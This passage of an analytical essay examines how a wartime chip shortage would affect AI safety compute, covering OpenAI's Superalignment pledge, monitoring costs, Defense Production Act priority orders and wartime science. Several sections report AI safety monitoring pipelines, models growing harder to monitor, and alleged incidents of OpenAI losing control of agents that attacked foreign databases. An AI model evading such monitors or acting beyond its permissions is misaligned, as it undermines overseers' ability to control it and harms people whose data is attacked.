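The promise was also literally for a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many people seem to have understood it as a fifth of the company's compute as it grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data center capacity grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. The table assumes that pace for all four years and shows how much of OpenAI's compute would go to safety under each reading.

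| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% of the July 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

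Even the most generous literal reading comes to about 2% of OpenAI's compute over the period. The figures would be higher if "secured" included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

### What the team received

Kahn spoke to about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work. They said the team never got close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. It had an ordinary budget, revised every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra chips for new projects, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's questions.

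In December 2023, the team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. He wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that it had become harder and harder to get the research done. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

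OpenAI told US senators in a letter that summer that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company and that it continued to uphold it. This could be literally true. If the commitment was company-wide and most of the compute could come in the last year, OpenAI had until July 2027 to deliver. But OpenAI has published no accounts that would let anyone check, and that schedule allowed it to provide almost no compute for the first three years, which was of little use to a team that lasted ten months.

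The lowest estimate comes from a later New Yorker investigation. According to Tech Brew's summary, the team got only around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. If that means 2% of the chips, and each was a third as fast as the company's average chip, the team had about 0.7% of the processing power.

| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| The team sometimes struggled for compute | Leike, under his own name |
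| OpenAI routinely refused its requests, and it never got close to 20% | About six unnamed people, in Kahn |
| The problems got worse after November 2023 | Five unnamed people, in Kahn; another says they were there from the start |
| The team got 1–2%, on the oldest hardware | The New Yorker, as Tech Brew retells it without identifying a source |
| The promise covered all safety work, and OpenAI is keeping it | OpenAI, in its letter to senators |

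Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, whose exit agreements at the time let it take back the shares of former employees who criticized it. Their account also matches Leike's, so the refusals probably happened, though the exact percentage is much less certain.

The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI added little evidence about the 20% and didn't settle what happened to it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products, as Piedmont Exedra reported, but she didn't say what share of compute went to safety. She also said that Superalignment ended in late 2024, when OpenAI closed her team, which conflicts with Kahn's report from May. The judge had told lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI, according to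 the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. One percent of that is $500 million, about three times what it would cost to rent four H100s for a year for each of 2,000 outside safety researchers.

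### Was the chip shortage to blame?

Office politics may be part of the explanation. In November 2023 Sutskever and other OpenAI board members voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board rehired Altman after a staff revolt, and Sutskever never returned to work. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about its compute. If losing him was the main problem, a safety team with a powerful ally could do much better in a wartime chip shortage. If the problems began before the firing, as one source insisted, the leadership probably never gave this research a high priority.

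OpenAI's compute was also growing quickly then. Its leaders refused a small team's requests while expecting to have several times as many chips a year or two later. In a war, they could not expect such growth, and every chip they gave to one team would have to come from another.

A kinder interpretation of the Superalignment team's end is that alignment researchers may find it easier to use the next model and its chips if they work beside the people training it. OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, agreed that critics had good reason to be skeptical, though he saw some merit in the move. But Altman and Brockman also said that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on Superalignment's work, which was theoretical and aimed at future, more powerful models.

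### Why the safety share is hard to measure

AI companies' accounts don't separate spending on safety from spending on other work. Epoch AI breaks down the spending of three companies, including Anthropic, into compute for research and development, other compute, staff and everything else. The first category combines alignment experiments with experiments that make models more capable.

Even a company that wanted to publish the share of its compute spent on safety would have to decide what counts as safety work. Training on human feedback makes a model both safer and more useful. Testing whether a model can hack into computers helps a company spot danger, but the capabilities team can also use the results to judge how good the model is. Counting published safety papers is easier, but it gives a theory paper that needed no chips the same weight as a paper that took a month of training runs.

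Monitoring has become the largest use of compute that is hard to classify as either safety or other work, at least at OpenAI. The company uses AI to watch its models during training and use. According to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, detectors that need little compute first check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more capable AI agents. An alarm can then reach staff, who have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity.

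In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. This figure is easy to confuse with the 20% promised in 2023, and Xataka's headline describes it as 20% of AI companies' resources, though the article corrects this. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors. Without that information, outsiders cannot calculate what share of the company's chips the monitoring uses.

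The share of compute that a company devotes to safety depends heavily on what counts as safety. In an invented example, a company has 100 units of compute. It uses 1 for alignment research, 2 for safety tests before release and 5 for training that makes its models both safer and more useful. Another 30 run AI agents, and monitoring those agents takes 6. Safety's share is 1% if only alignment research counts, but 14% if the tests, training and monitoring count too.

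| What the company counts as safety | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Alignment research only | 1% |
| Alignment research and safety tests | 3% |
| The same, plus monitoring | 9% |
| The same, plus training that serves both purposes | 14% |

If the company doubled its monitoring and halved its alignment research, its safety share by the third definition would rise from 9% to 14.5%, even though its alignment researchers would have half as many chips. A wartime government or company could make this kind of change and truthfully report that safety spending had risen.

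Monitoring helps alignment research to some extent. OpenAI says it gives broad visibility into how its models behave and reveals opportunities to improve their alignment. But most of the compute goes into repeatedly checking for the same kinds of behavior, and researchers can learn from the flagged cases with little additional compute.

Companies' other commitments since 2025 are no easier to convert into a share of compute. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was "investing significantly more" in its ability to step in when a model misbehaves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), but it gave no amount. There seems to be no reliable public figure for Anthropic and no well-known one for Google DeepMind.

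Outside assessors could eventually help check how companies divide their compute. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months, and OpenAI will provide the compute for its tests. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but says it falls short of Altman's pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees. The assignments described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* include studying whether models work against their developers and whether monitoring would catch them. None of the assignments is to audit how OpenAI divides its chips, though people with that much access would be well placed to do so.

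### What OpenAI cut in 2026, and what it added

In 2026 OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, to free compute for coding and business products. Video generation uses a lot of chips, and Sora presumably earned less per chip than those products.

AI companies seem to cut whatever earns least for the chips it uses. Applied strictly, that rule would eliminate alignment research before any paid product, because the research earns nothing directly. But closing a research team that uses 1% of a company's chips frees only 1%. Anthropic could have saved more by cutting service to free users, on whom it spent up to 7% of its compute budget in the first half of 2026. Alignment research's small size gives it some protection when a company is looking for big savings. It gives less protection when teams compete for a few spare chips, which is how Superalignment lost out.

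OpenAI also added safety work during the shortage, in a year when cloud companies were turning customers away. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all tool-using inference by GPT-6 Astra, its strongest released model. For Astra, this includes customers' use, at what the company calls a "significant compute cost". A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost of the internal monitoring on to customers. The added monitoring suggests that companies don't always cut safety work first in a shortage.

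OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes measures that slow the company's releases: pauses in internal training, the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and new safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and says the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

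In a shortage, AI companies would probably cut research that can wait, though the evidence is only a small number of decisions at OpenAI. Those decisions don't quite fit a rule of cutting safety first or cutting whatever earns least. OpenAI devoted compute to monitoring because it had lost control of its agents and because Astra was too dangerous to run without monitoring. Monitoring therefore protects revenue, even though nobody buys it. Superalignment, by contrast, was preparing for systems that did not exist yet, and no release depended on its results.

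### Which way would a war push?

The revenue from serving customers would give AI companies a reason to cut alignment research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $5.40 for each dollar of compute it used to serve users. At that rate, moving $10 million of compute from alignment experiments to customers would bring in about $54 million. This rate is an average, and extra compute would earn that much only if customers were waiting for it. During a war, many customers would be waiting, and prices would probably be higher too. A government that wanted more AI for its own use would add to the pressure to cut alignment research.

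Suppose a company gave 5% of its compute to safety before the war and then cut that share to 2%. This 60% cut is larger than the 41% loss at which alignment would break even in the break-even model's first example, and total alignment work before AI reached a given level would fall by about 15%. If the company cut the share to 1%, that work would fall by about 35%.

Companies would also be tempted to cut monitoring, because without it they could run about 20% more agents on the same chips. Monitoring agents well may also take more compute over time, since OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they get more capable, and reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

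Fear of another incident would instead push compute toward safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI put growth before safety and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges attacks on foreign government databases that held health information. No court has ruled on these claims. In peacetime such a break-in leads to an apology and perhaps a lawsuit, but during a war over Taiwan a foreign government could mistake it for an American attack. The US government would then have its own reasons to insist on monitoring and containment, though not on research into how to align later systems.

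Pressure from staff looks weaker. At least six other safety researchers left OpenAI in the months around Leike's resignation, and the company still disbanded his team. By 2026, current and former employees were warning of a near-term loss of control over AI, which probably embarrassed their employer more than the resignations did. But in a chip shortage, researchers who quit in protest may not find the compute to continue their work elsewhere.

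A war might make companies more willing to delay a model for safety reasons, because they would lose less ground to rivals. OpenAI says its training pause hurt it competitively, and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. When time horizons double every four months, a rival's horizon grows by about 27% during a six-week delay. A year after compute stopped growing, the doubling time would be about 19 months by the earlier estimate, and the rival would gain only about 5% during the same delay. But chips would also be harder to spare, so companies might agree to longer safety reviews and still refuse the compute for more alignment experiments.

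The split would then depend largely on the rules for releasing a model. If a company can't deploy a system without a safety case, the people who write safety cases will get chips even in a severe shortage. OpenAI wrote its current rules itself, and it committed to outside assessments under the White House Accord, which is voluntary. A government that urgently wanted a new model could ask OpenAI to waive these requirements.

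## How much of the remaining compute would the military take?

Going by its peacetime contracts, the US military would need less than 1% of the world's AI compute. In a war over Taiwan it might want ten times as much, or far more if cyber and intelligence work came to depend on large numbers of AI agents. US law already gives the military priority for new chips, and probably for rented cloud capacity. It has a weaker claim to the chips that companies run for themselves.

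### What the Defense Production Act allows

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to accept federal contracts for materials and services and put them ahead of other work for the sake of national defense (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). The Commerce Department runs this system for most industrial goods and lets the Defense Department and other agencies use it (15 CFR part 700).

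An agency uses the power by putting a priority rating on an order. The usual rating is DO, and a few of the most urgent programs get the higher rating, DX. Under *11.603 Procedures*, part of the federal procurement rules, DX orders go before DO orders, and both go before unrated ones. By a commonly cited estimate, the Pentagon places about 300,000 rated orders a year. Most of them probably delay nobody, because the supplier can fill them along with its other work.

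Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities directly. The Commerce Department could tell a chip company to reserve part of its output for the military, or cap the number of chips that go to a particular use. The rules limit this power to cases where ratings would not be enough or would badly disrupt the civilian economy, and the government has rarely used it since the Cold War. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep some masks and gloves from leaving the country.

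According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must first find that a material is scarce and critical, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without real hardship in the civilian market. The Act requires this finding for controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market, but not for an ordinary rated order. AI chips would easily meet the requirement after the loss of Taiwan.

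Most of these powers are temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the stopgap spending law, moved their expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. Congress had not replaced the stopgap by December 3, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, but they can arguably keep placing rated orders under contracts already rated, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, lists two lapses in the last 40 years. One ran from October 1990 through August 1991 and covered the whole Gulf War, when the government placed priority orders under other laws. A lapse at the start of a Taiwan war would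 therefore be awkward but probably brief.

A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would extend the Act to 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president would almost certainly declare an emergency in a war over Taiwan, so this limit would change little.

### One order for AI chips

Suppose an American supplier has 12,000 AI chips to deliver in June: 8,000 to a cloud company, 3,000 to an AI developer and 1,000 to a university. The Defense Department then places a DO-rated order for 4,000 chips, also due in June.

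The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject the order. It can refuse if it does not sell such chips or if the buyer rejects its normal terms, but not because it has promised the chips to someone else. It also cannot charge the government extra for priority.

Next, the supplier works out whether it can fill every order on time. If it can't, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Preferential scheduling* (2026) requires it to divert chips from unrated customers, even chips that are finished and ready to ship. The rules do not specify which unrated customers should lose their chips.

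| Customer | June delivery before the rated order | If the supplier cuts everyone equally | If it protects its largest customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Cloud company | 8,000 | 5,333 | 8,000 |
| AI developer | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| University | 1,000 | 667 | 0 |

In the last column, an order for a third of the chips leaves two of the three civilian customers with none. This outcome seems more realistic, because Nvidia and the cloud companies both favored some customers over others in the recent shortages.

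Suppose a DX order for 9,000 chips then arrives, also for June. It takes 9,000 of the 12,000 chips. The earlier DO order gets the remaining 3,000, which leaves it 1,000 short, and every unrated customer waits.

The supplier also has to pass the rating on to its own suppliers when it orders parts. Micron's American plants and TSMC's fab in Arizona would have to fill those orders before other customers' orders. SK Hynix in South Korea would not have to. The US has supply agreements with South Korea and other allies, but they are voluntary. With most factories out of reach, a rating would mainly affect who gets the few chips that arrive, since it cannot increase the supply.

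Customers whose orders are displaced can do little about it, because the Act protects a supplier from damages for delays that result from obeying a rated order. That section of the Act is one of the few that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

### What happened to other buyers in 2020–2021

Both the Trump and Biden administrations gave priority to contracts for Covid-19 vaccines. This delayed other buyers, including Horizon Therapeutics, which sold Tepezza, a drug for an eye disease that can threaten sight. Catalent made the drug for Horizon in a plant that could also produce vaccines. In December 2020 Horizon announced that it had lost its production slots to government vaccine orders. Patients went without new supplies until about April 2021.

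Foreign vaccine makers had trouble too. American suppliers of filters and of the plastic bags that line vaccine tanks had to serve US vaccine makers first. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume, publicly asked President Biden to let raw materials through. American officials replied, correctly, that they had not banned exports, but so little was left over that the effect on foreign buyers may have been much the same. In June the administration removed the priority ratings from supplies for three vaccines that Americans were not yet using.

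An AI chip shortage could have similar side effects. A rated order can use up a supplier's capacity before the supplier gets to a safety group's order, without any official deciding that the group should lose its chips. The vaccine shortages eased as manufacturers expanded production, but chipmakers could not do that for several years after a war.

### Can the government claim existing data centers?

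A rated order for new chips does not affect chips that are already installed. To get more compute quickly, the military would have to turn to data centers that are already running.

Title I seems to let the Pentagon demand priority for cloud computing, since it covers services as well as materials and the Pentagon already buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. If an agency adds a rating to an existing contract, the supplier has to give it preference from the day it receives the change, according to the eCFR's *Changes or cancellations of priority ratings and rated orders*. A cloud company might therefore have to move its other customers, whose contracts are unrated, off its chips. Nobody seems to have tested this in court, and the rules mostly describe factories and deliveries rather than customers who are already using a machine.

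The military would have a harder time claiming chips that a company uses only for its own work. The regulations let a supplier reject a rated order for something it provides only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to about the amount it sold. Meta could use this rule to protect the chips it uses to choose posts and ads. SpaceX could not easily use it for the data center it rents to Anthropic. OpenAI sells access to its models rather than to its chips, so the government could probably order model time from OpenAI but might not be able to order the chips.

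| What the government wants | How it could get it | Who would lose compute |
|---|---|---|
| New chips from an American supplier | A rated order | Whichever unrated customers the supplier chooses |
| Cloud capacity that a company sells | A rated contract for a service | Other cloud customers, including AI companies that rent |
| Chips a company uses only for itself | A deal with the company, allocation or a new law | The company's own products and research |
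| Time on the government's own clusters | A decision by the agency that runs them | Mostly university researchers |

The last row needs no special powers at all, so in a war the government could start there.

Seizing a data center would be harder. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority. Some older laws still let the government take over a plant that refuses a compulsory military order, but Congress wrote them with factories in mind. Congress could pass a new law quickly, so this gap would matter mostly in the first weeks of a war.

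The government might not need to force companies to give up compute. When munitions ran low during the war with Iran, Trump used the part of the Act that lets companies and officials draw up voluntary agreements, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. In March 2020, within weeks of the coronavirus outbreak reaching the US, government laboratories and companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered computing time for research on the virus. AI companies that have military contracts and want friendly regulators would probably also offer some of their capacity early in a war, and they would choose what to give up.

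China's National Defense Mobilization Law, in force since 2010, lets the government requisition civilian equipment and facilities once it orders a mobilization, and the owners must accept compensation. State-owned telecom companies run many of the country's data centers. The Chinese government could therefore move civilian users off existing chips faster than the US government could, though it has far fewer chips to take.

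### How much compute the military buys now

The Pentagon's main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, is worth up to $9 billion from December 2022 to mid-2028, or about $1.6 billion a year. In July 2025 the Pentagon also signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If it spent all $800 million in one year, cloud and AI contracts together would total about $2.4 billion that year.

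Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The Pentagon's total of $2.4 billion is about a third of 1% of that. The comparison is rough, because the companies' figure covers buildings and equipment that last for years, while the Pentagon pays for use. At March 2026 rents, $2.4 billion would pay for about 120,000 H100s for a year, or 0.7% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in the world. Actual use is lower, because the total counts contract ceilings, which can exceed what is spent, and much of the money goes on ordinary storage and software.

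Secret work could add a lot to military demand. The National Security Agency has a separate cloud contract with Amazon worth up to $10 billion, and the CIA shares a larger one with other intelligence agencies. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, with construction starting in 2026. Not all of those customers are military, but Amazon evidently expects government demand to grow well beyond today's contracts.

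A drone needs only a small processor, so a large drone budget can make the military's current need for AI compute look greater than it is. The defense request for fiscal 2027 includes $53.6 billion for drones alone, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), though Congress had not approved it by mid-November. One of Nvidia's modules for robots and drones does about a sixtieth as many operations per second as an H100, so ten million of them would equal about 170,000 H100s, or around 1% of the world total. Samsung makes the processor for that module, on an older process than the one TSMC uses for the H100.

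Missiles, radars and aircraft mostly use older chips, because their designers need parts that survive heat and shock and often keep the same parts for decades. Taiwan makes some of these chips, including some for the F-35 fighter, so a war would cause a serious shortage of them. The military would put priority ratings on its orders, which would mostly delay orders from makers of cars and industrial equipment. Production lines for these older chips cannot make an H100, so filling the military's orders would take little compute from AI research.

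### A small part of the stock, or most of the new chips

The table compares how much compute two kinds of military claim would leave for everyone else. It uses the earlier example of a chip cutoff, in which the world starts with 100 units of compute, 5 new units arrive each year, and every chip fails after four years.

| Military claim | War begins | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
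|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98 | 90 | 68 | 20 |
| 5% of the existing stock, no new chips | 95 | 94 | 86 | 66 | 20 |
| 80% of new chips, none of the existing stock | 100 | 94 | 82 | 56 | 4 |

If the military took 5% of the existing stock, it would get as much compute on the first day as the factories deliver in a year. Everyone else would lose the equivalent of about one month of growth at the prewar pace. Five percent of the real stock would be 800,000 H100-equivalents, almost seven times what the Pentagon would rent under its contracts.

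If all civilian users lost 5% of their compute, alignment and capabilities research would lose the same share, as in a slightly deeper chip shortage. In the break-even model's first example, where alignment depends less on compute, this would increase alignment work by under 2%.

But the cuts would probably be uneven. All the outside safety researchers in the earlier example use only 8,000 chips, a hundredth of the 800,000. A cloud company could take compute from them and from thousands of other small customers before it took any from Anthropic. Outside alignment researchers would then lose their chips while capabilities research continued at almost full speed. A government could spare AI research entirely by asking for chips from advertising or video services instead.

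After a year, the military's claim on new chips leaves civilians with only about 4% less compute than they would otherwise have. By the fourth year, the old chips have failed and the military owns 16 of the 20 units left. Real chips would not all fail at once, so the military's share would grow more slowly, but anyone who needed replacements would have trouble getting them, and new companies would struggle to start. Large AI companies would suffer too, although they might get rated orders of their own if they did military work.

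A military that needed compute quickly would want existing chips, even though it has a clearer legal right to new ones. In a long war, it would probably want both.

### Could cyber and intelligence work need far more?

Peacetime contracts are a weak guide to demand in a war between two countries with advanced AI. AI agents can search software for security flaws, break into networks, repair their own side's systems, translate intercepted messages and look through satellite images. Each side would be trying to find flaws before the other did, so it would be hard to know when to stop searching.

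The cost of running agents gives a rough idea of how much compute the military might use. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent, and Anthropic earned about $5.40 for every dollar of compute it used to serve users. If both figures apply, an agent uses about 74 cents of compute an hour, or roughly a third of an H100 at March 2026 rents. A million agents running all year would then need about 315,000 H100s, or about 2% of the world's stock. Ten million would need 20%. Agents on harder tasks could use much more.

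US Cyber Command's main force has about 6,000 people, so a million AI agents would mean more than 160 per person. People would have trouble checking that much work. The military would also need secure data centers for classified material, and most commercial ones don't meet its rules and would take time to convert. In the first year, these limits could hold down military demand more than any lack of money or legal authority.

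The Pentagon's current contract ceilings might not hold for long. The share of OpenAI's research compute used by its internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If the Pentagon's contracts grew as much from their current ceilings, they would cover the rental of 12 million H100s, three quarters of the world total. That is an extreme case, and the war would probably end or change first. A tenfold rise, to about 7% of the stock, seems a more reasonable guess for the first year or two. Civilian defenders would add to that share. The Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so power companies and hospitals under cyberattack could also get priority.

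Cyber work also needs the best models, which puts more of the demand on frontier developers. Anthropic uses up to a third of its compute budget to serve customers. A government could take all of that capacity, and would presumably pay for it, before the company had to give up any research compute. If the government wanted more, Anthropic would have to choose which research to stop, unless officials decided for it.

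## What happened to civilian science in past wars?

In both world wars, governments moved many of their best scientists from their own research to weapons and military medicine. American spending on research grew enormously in World War II, but it went to fewer subjects, and scientists could publish less of what they found. Judging from this record, a government at war over Taiwan would support a lot of AI research, including the safety research its own projects needed.

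### The First World War split science in two

In World War I, all the main powers put chemists to work on poison gas. Fritz Haber led the German group, which included the physicist James Franck. Victor Grignard, a 1912 Nobel laureate, led the French group, and James Bryant Conant worked in the American one. But the best-measured damage to science came from the break in contact between the two sides, which also hurt scientists who never worked on weapons.

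Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured part of the break in scientific contact during World War I using the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journals when they arrived. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard. In 1917 it took about 500. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose only from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses from 1900 to 1914 and seven from 1915 to 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926, so the four-year war disrupted contact for about twelve years.

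Scientists also largely stopped citing the other side's new work. In about 35,000 papers from 1905 to 1930, the share of references to recent enemy research fell by about 85%, compared with references to research from home. Scientists probably hadn't seen the newer work, since citations to the enemy's prewar research showed no such fall. Many scientists had publicly taken sides, but hostility would probably have reduced citations to the older work too.

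Iaria and colleagues tested whether this reduced scientists' output by comparing fields that had relied on enemy research with fields that had not. The table shows whose leading research two groups of American scientists cited before the war, as an indication of where they got their best ideas.

| Source of leading research cited before the war | US biochemists | US biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy camp, mainly Germany | 32% | 6% |
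| Allied countries, mainly Britain | 12% | 27% |
| United States | 56% | 67% |

The study followed 8,734 university scientists with an equation that, in simplified form, is

$$Y_{it} = \beta\,(R_i \times P_t) + s_i + d_t.$$

$Y_{it}$ is the number of papers that scientist $i$ published in year $t$, and $R_i$ is how much the scientist's field and country had relied on leading enemy research. $P_t$ is 0 up to 1914 and 1 afterward, $s_i$ is the scientist's usual output, and $d_t$ is the year's effect on everyone's output. A negative $\beta$ means that scientists who had relied more on enemy research lost more output.

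After the First World War began in 1914, scientists who had relied more on research from enemy countries clearly published less. American biochemists, who had relied on it more than American biologists, published about a third fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had changed as the biologists' did. The loss was at least twice as large for reliance on the most-cited 1% of enemy research as for reliance on the top 3%, and the most productive scientists lost the most papers. Scientists who had relied on enemy research had not caught up by 1930.

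The study's results hold up well against the obvious objections. They remain when the chemists, who did the most weapons work, are excluded, and obituaries show that the scientists who relied on foreign research did not die at a higher rate than others. But because the study compares groups with each other, it cannot be used to estimate how much research the war prevented in total.

The two sides' research topics also became less alike. Iaria and colleagues used software to compare paper titles, translated into English, and found that titles from opposing sides grew less similar. Leaving out chemistry hardly changed this result, so weapons work was probably not the main reason. Papers from neutral countries showed no such change.

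Outside alignment researchers depend on companies' open models, some of them Chinese, much as American biochemists depended on German laboratories. Access to models is a closer parallel to 1914 than access to papers, which anyone could still download during a war over Taiwan without a 500-day delay. If new releases stopped and the 1914 pattern held, the researchers doing the best work on recent models would lose the most.

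### The Second World War put most top physicists on military problems

In June 1940, Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee for military research. A year later it became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush in charge. Until then, the federal government had paid for very little outside research except in agriculture. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how Bush's committee decided to hire universities and companies by contract instead of doing the research itself.

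OSRD's budget rose from $6.2 million in its first year to $142.5 million two years later. In total, it spent over $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. Scientists joined even faster than its funding grew, and by October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, its research already involved 78% of America's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists.

Many of the physicists went to the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, which developed radar and had over 4,000 employees at its peak. Others studied atomic fission at universities including Chicago, Columbia and Berkeley, until the Army took over the program in 1943 as part of the Manhattan Project. OSRD also had an office that handled draft deferments for its contractors' staff, which probably gave younger scientists another reason to join.

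The subjects of OSRD's patents differed sharply from those of prewar American patents. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat matched OSRD's contracts to the patents they produced. Radar accounted for 6.6% of OSRD's patents, compared with 0.2% of all American patents from 1933 to 1940. For ammunition and explosives, the figures were 5.8% and 0.2%.

Historians know much less about which research stopped. A new radar set was documented in a contract, a report and perhaps a patent, but a physicist who dropped an experiment in 1941 may have left no record of it. OSRD clearly paid mostly for applied work. Conant, by then one of its leaders, thought basic research should be done before a crisis. In medicine, OSRD moved researchers from peacetime diseases to work soldiers needed, such as treatments for malaria and wounds.

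### How OSRD rationed people and materials

The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had plenty of money but not enough top scientists, so it ranked its projects and gave the best people and scarce materials to the most urgent ones. Radar, fission and penicillin were near the top of the list. When penicillin was scarce, OSRD's medical committee divided the supply among the doctors testing it.

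OSRD's first requirement was that a project should help win the war. It spent heavily on simpler rockets but put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rocketry, because it saw advanced rockets as weapons for future wars. Alignment research on systems that might exist in ten years would be in a similar position to advanced rocketry, while research to keep this year's military AI agents under control would have a much better claim to support.

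Once a project had funding, its scientists had a lot of freedom. A contract stated the problem in general terms and required a final report by a certain date, but it left the method to the researchers. Contracts often ran for only about six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work was going well. If the government wanted an alignment problem solved, a team with such a contract could choose its own experiments.

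OSRD also preferred laboratories that could start quickly with the staff and equipment they already had. Ten states got 90% of its spending, and MIT and Caltech together got over a third. Senator Harley Kilgore complained that a few universities and big companies were getting most of the money. An AI program run on the same principle would go first to the companies with the largest data centers.

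Medical research was more open to small groups. OSRD invited proposals from individual laboratories, and over 30 committees of medical researchers graded them. This worked because many doctors could study parts of a problem separately, such as by testing different drugs against malaria, while the parts of a radar system had to work together. Alignment experiments on small models look more like the malaria research, so a government could easily divide them among many groups.

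### Secrecy, and what lasted after the war

In 1940 Congress let the Patent Office order an invention kept secret and withhold the patent until the order was lifted. According to *Crisis Innovation*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), at the war's height these orders covered more than half of the patents, and in some cases 90%, in fields such as radar, atomic energy and cryptography. The fields also included synthetic materials and oil refining, which had many civilian uses.

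Inside OSRD, the weapons divisions could tell each other only what their work required. The medical committee was more open, organizing meetings of its researchers and circulating non-confidential progress reports. The United States also exchanged secrets with Britain. In 1940 a British mission brought over the cavity magnetron, a source of powerful microwaves that became the basis of the American radar program. American alignment researchers in a secret program might be able to work with British colleagues but not with most others in their field.

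The wartime choice of research subjects affected patenting for decades. At the war's height, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, almost twice the share at the peak of the Cold War. Gross and Sampat compared combinations of county and technology, such as electronics around Boston, by how much OSRD had contributed to their patents in the 1940s. Before 1940, the combinations that later got a lot of OSRD research had grown at similar rates to those that got less. By 1970, those with the most produced 40 to 50% more patents a year than those with none.

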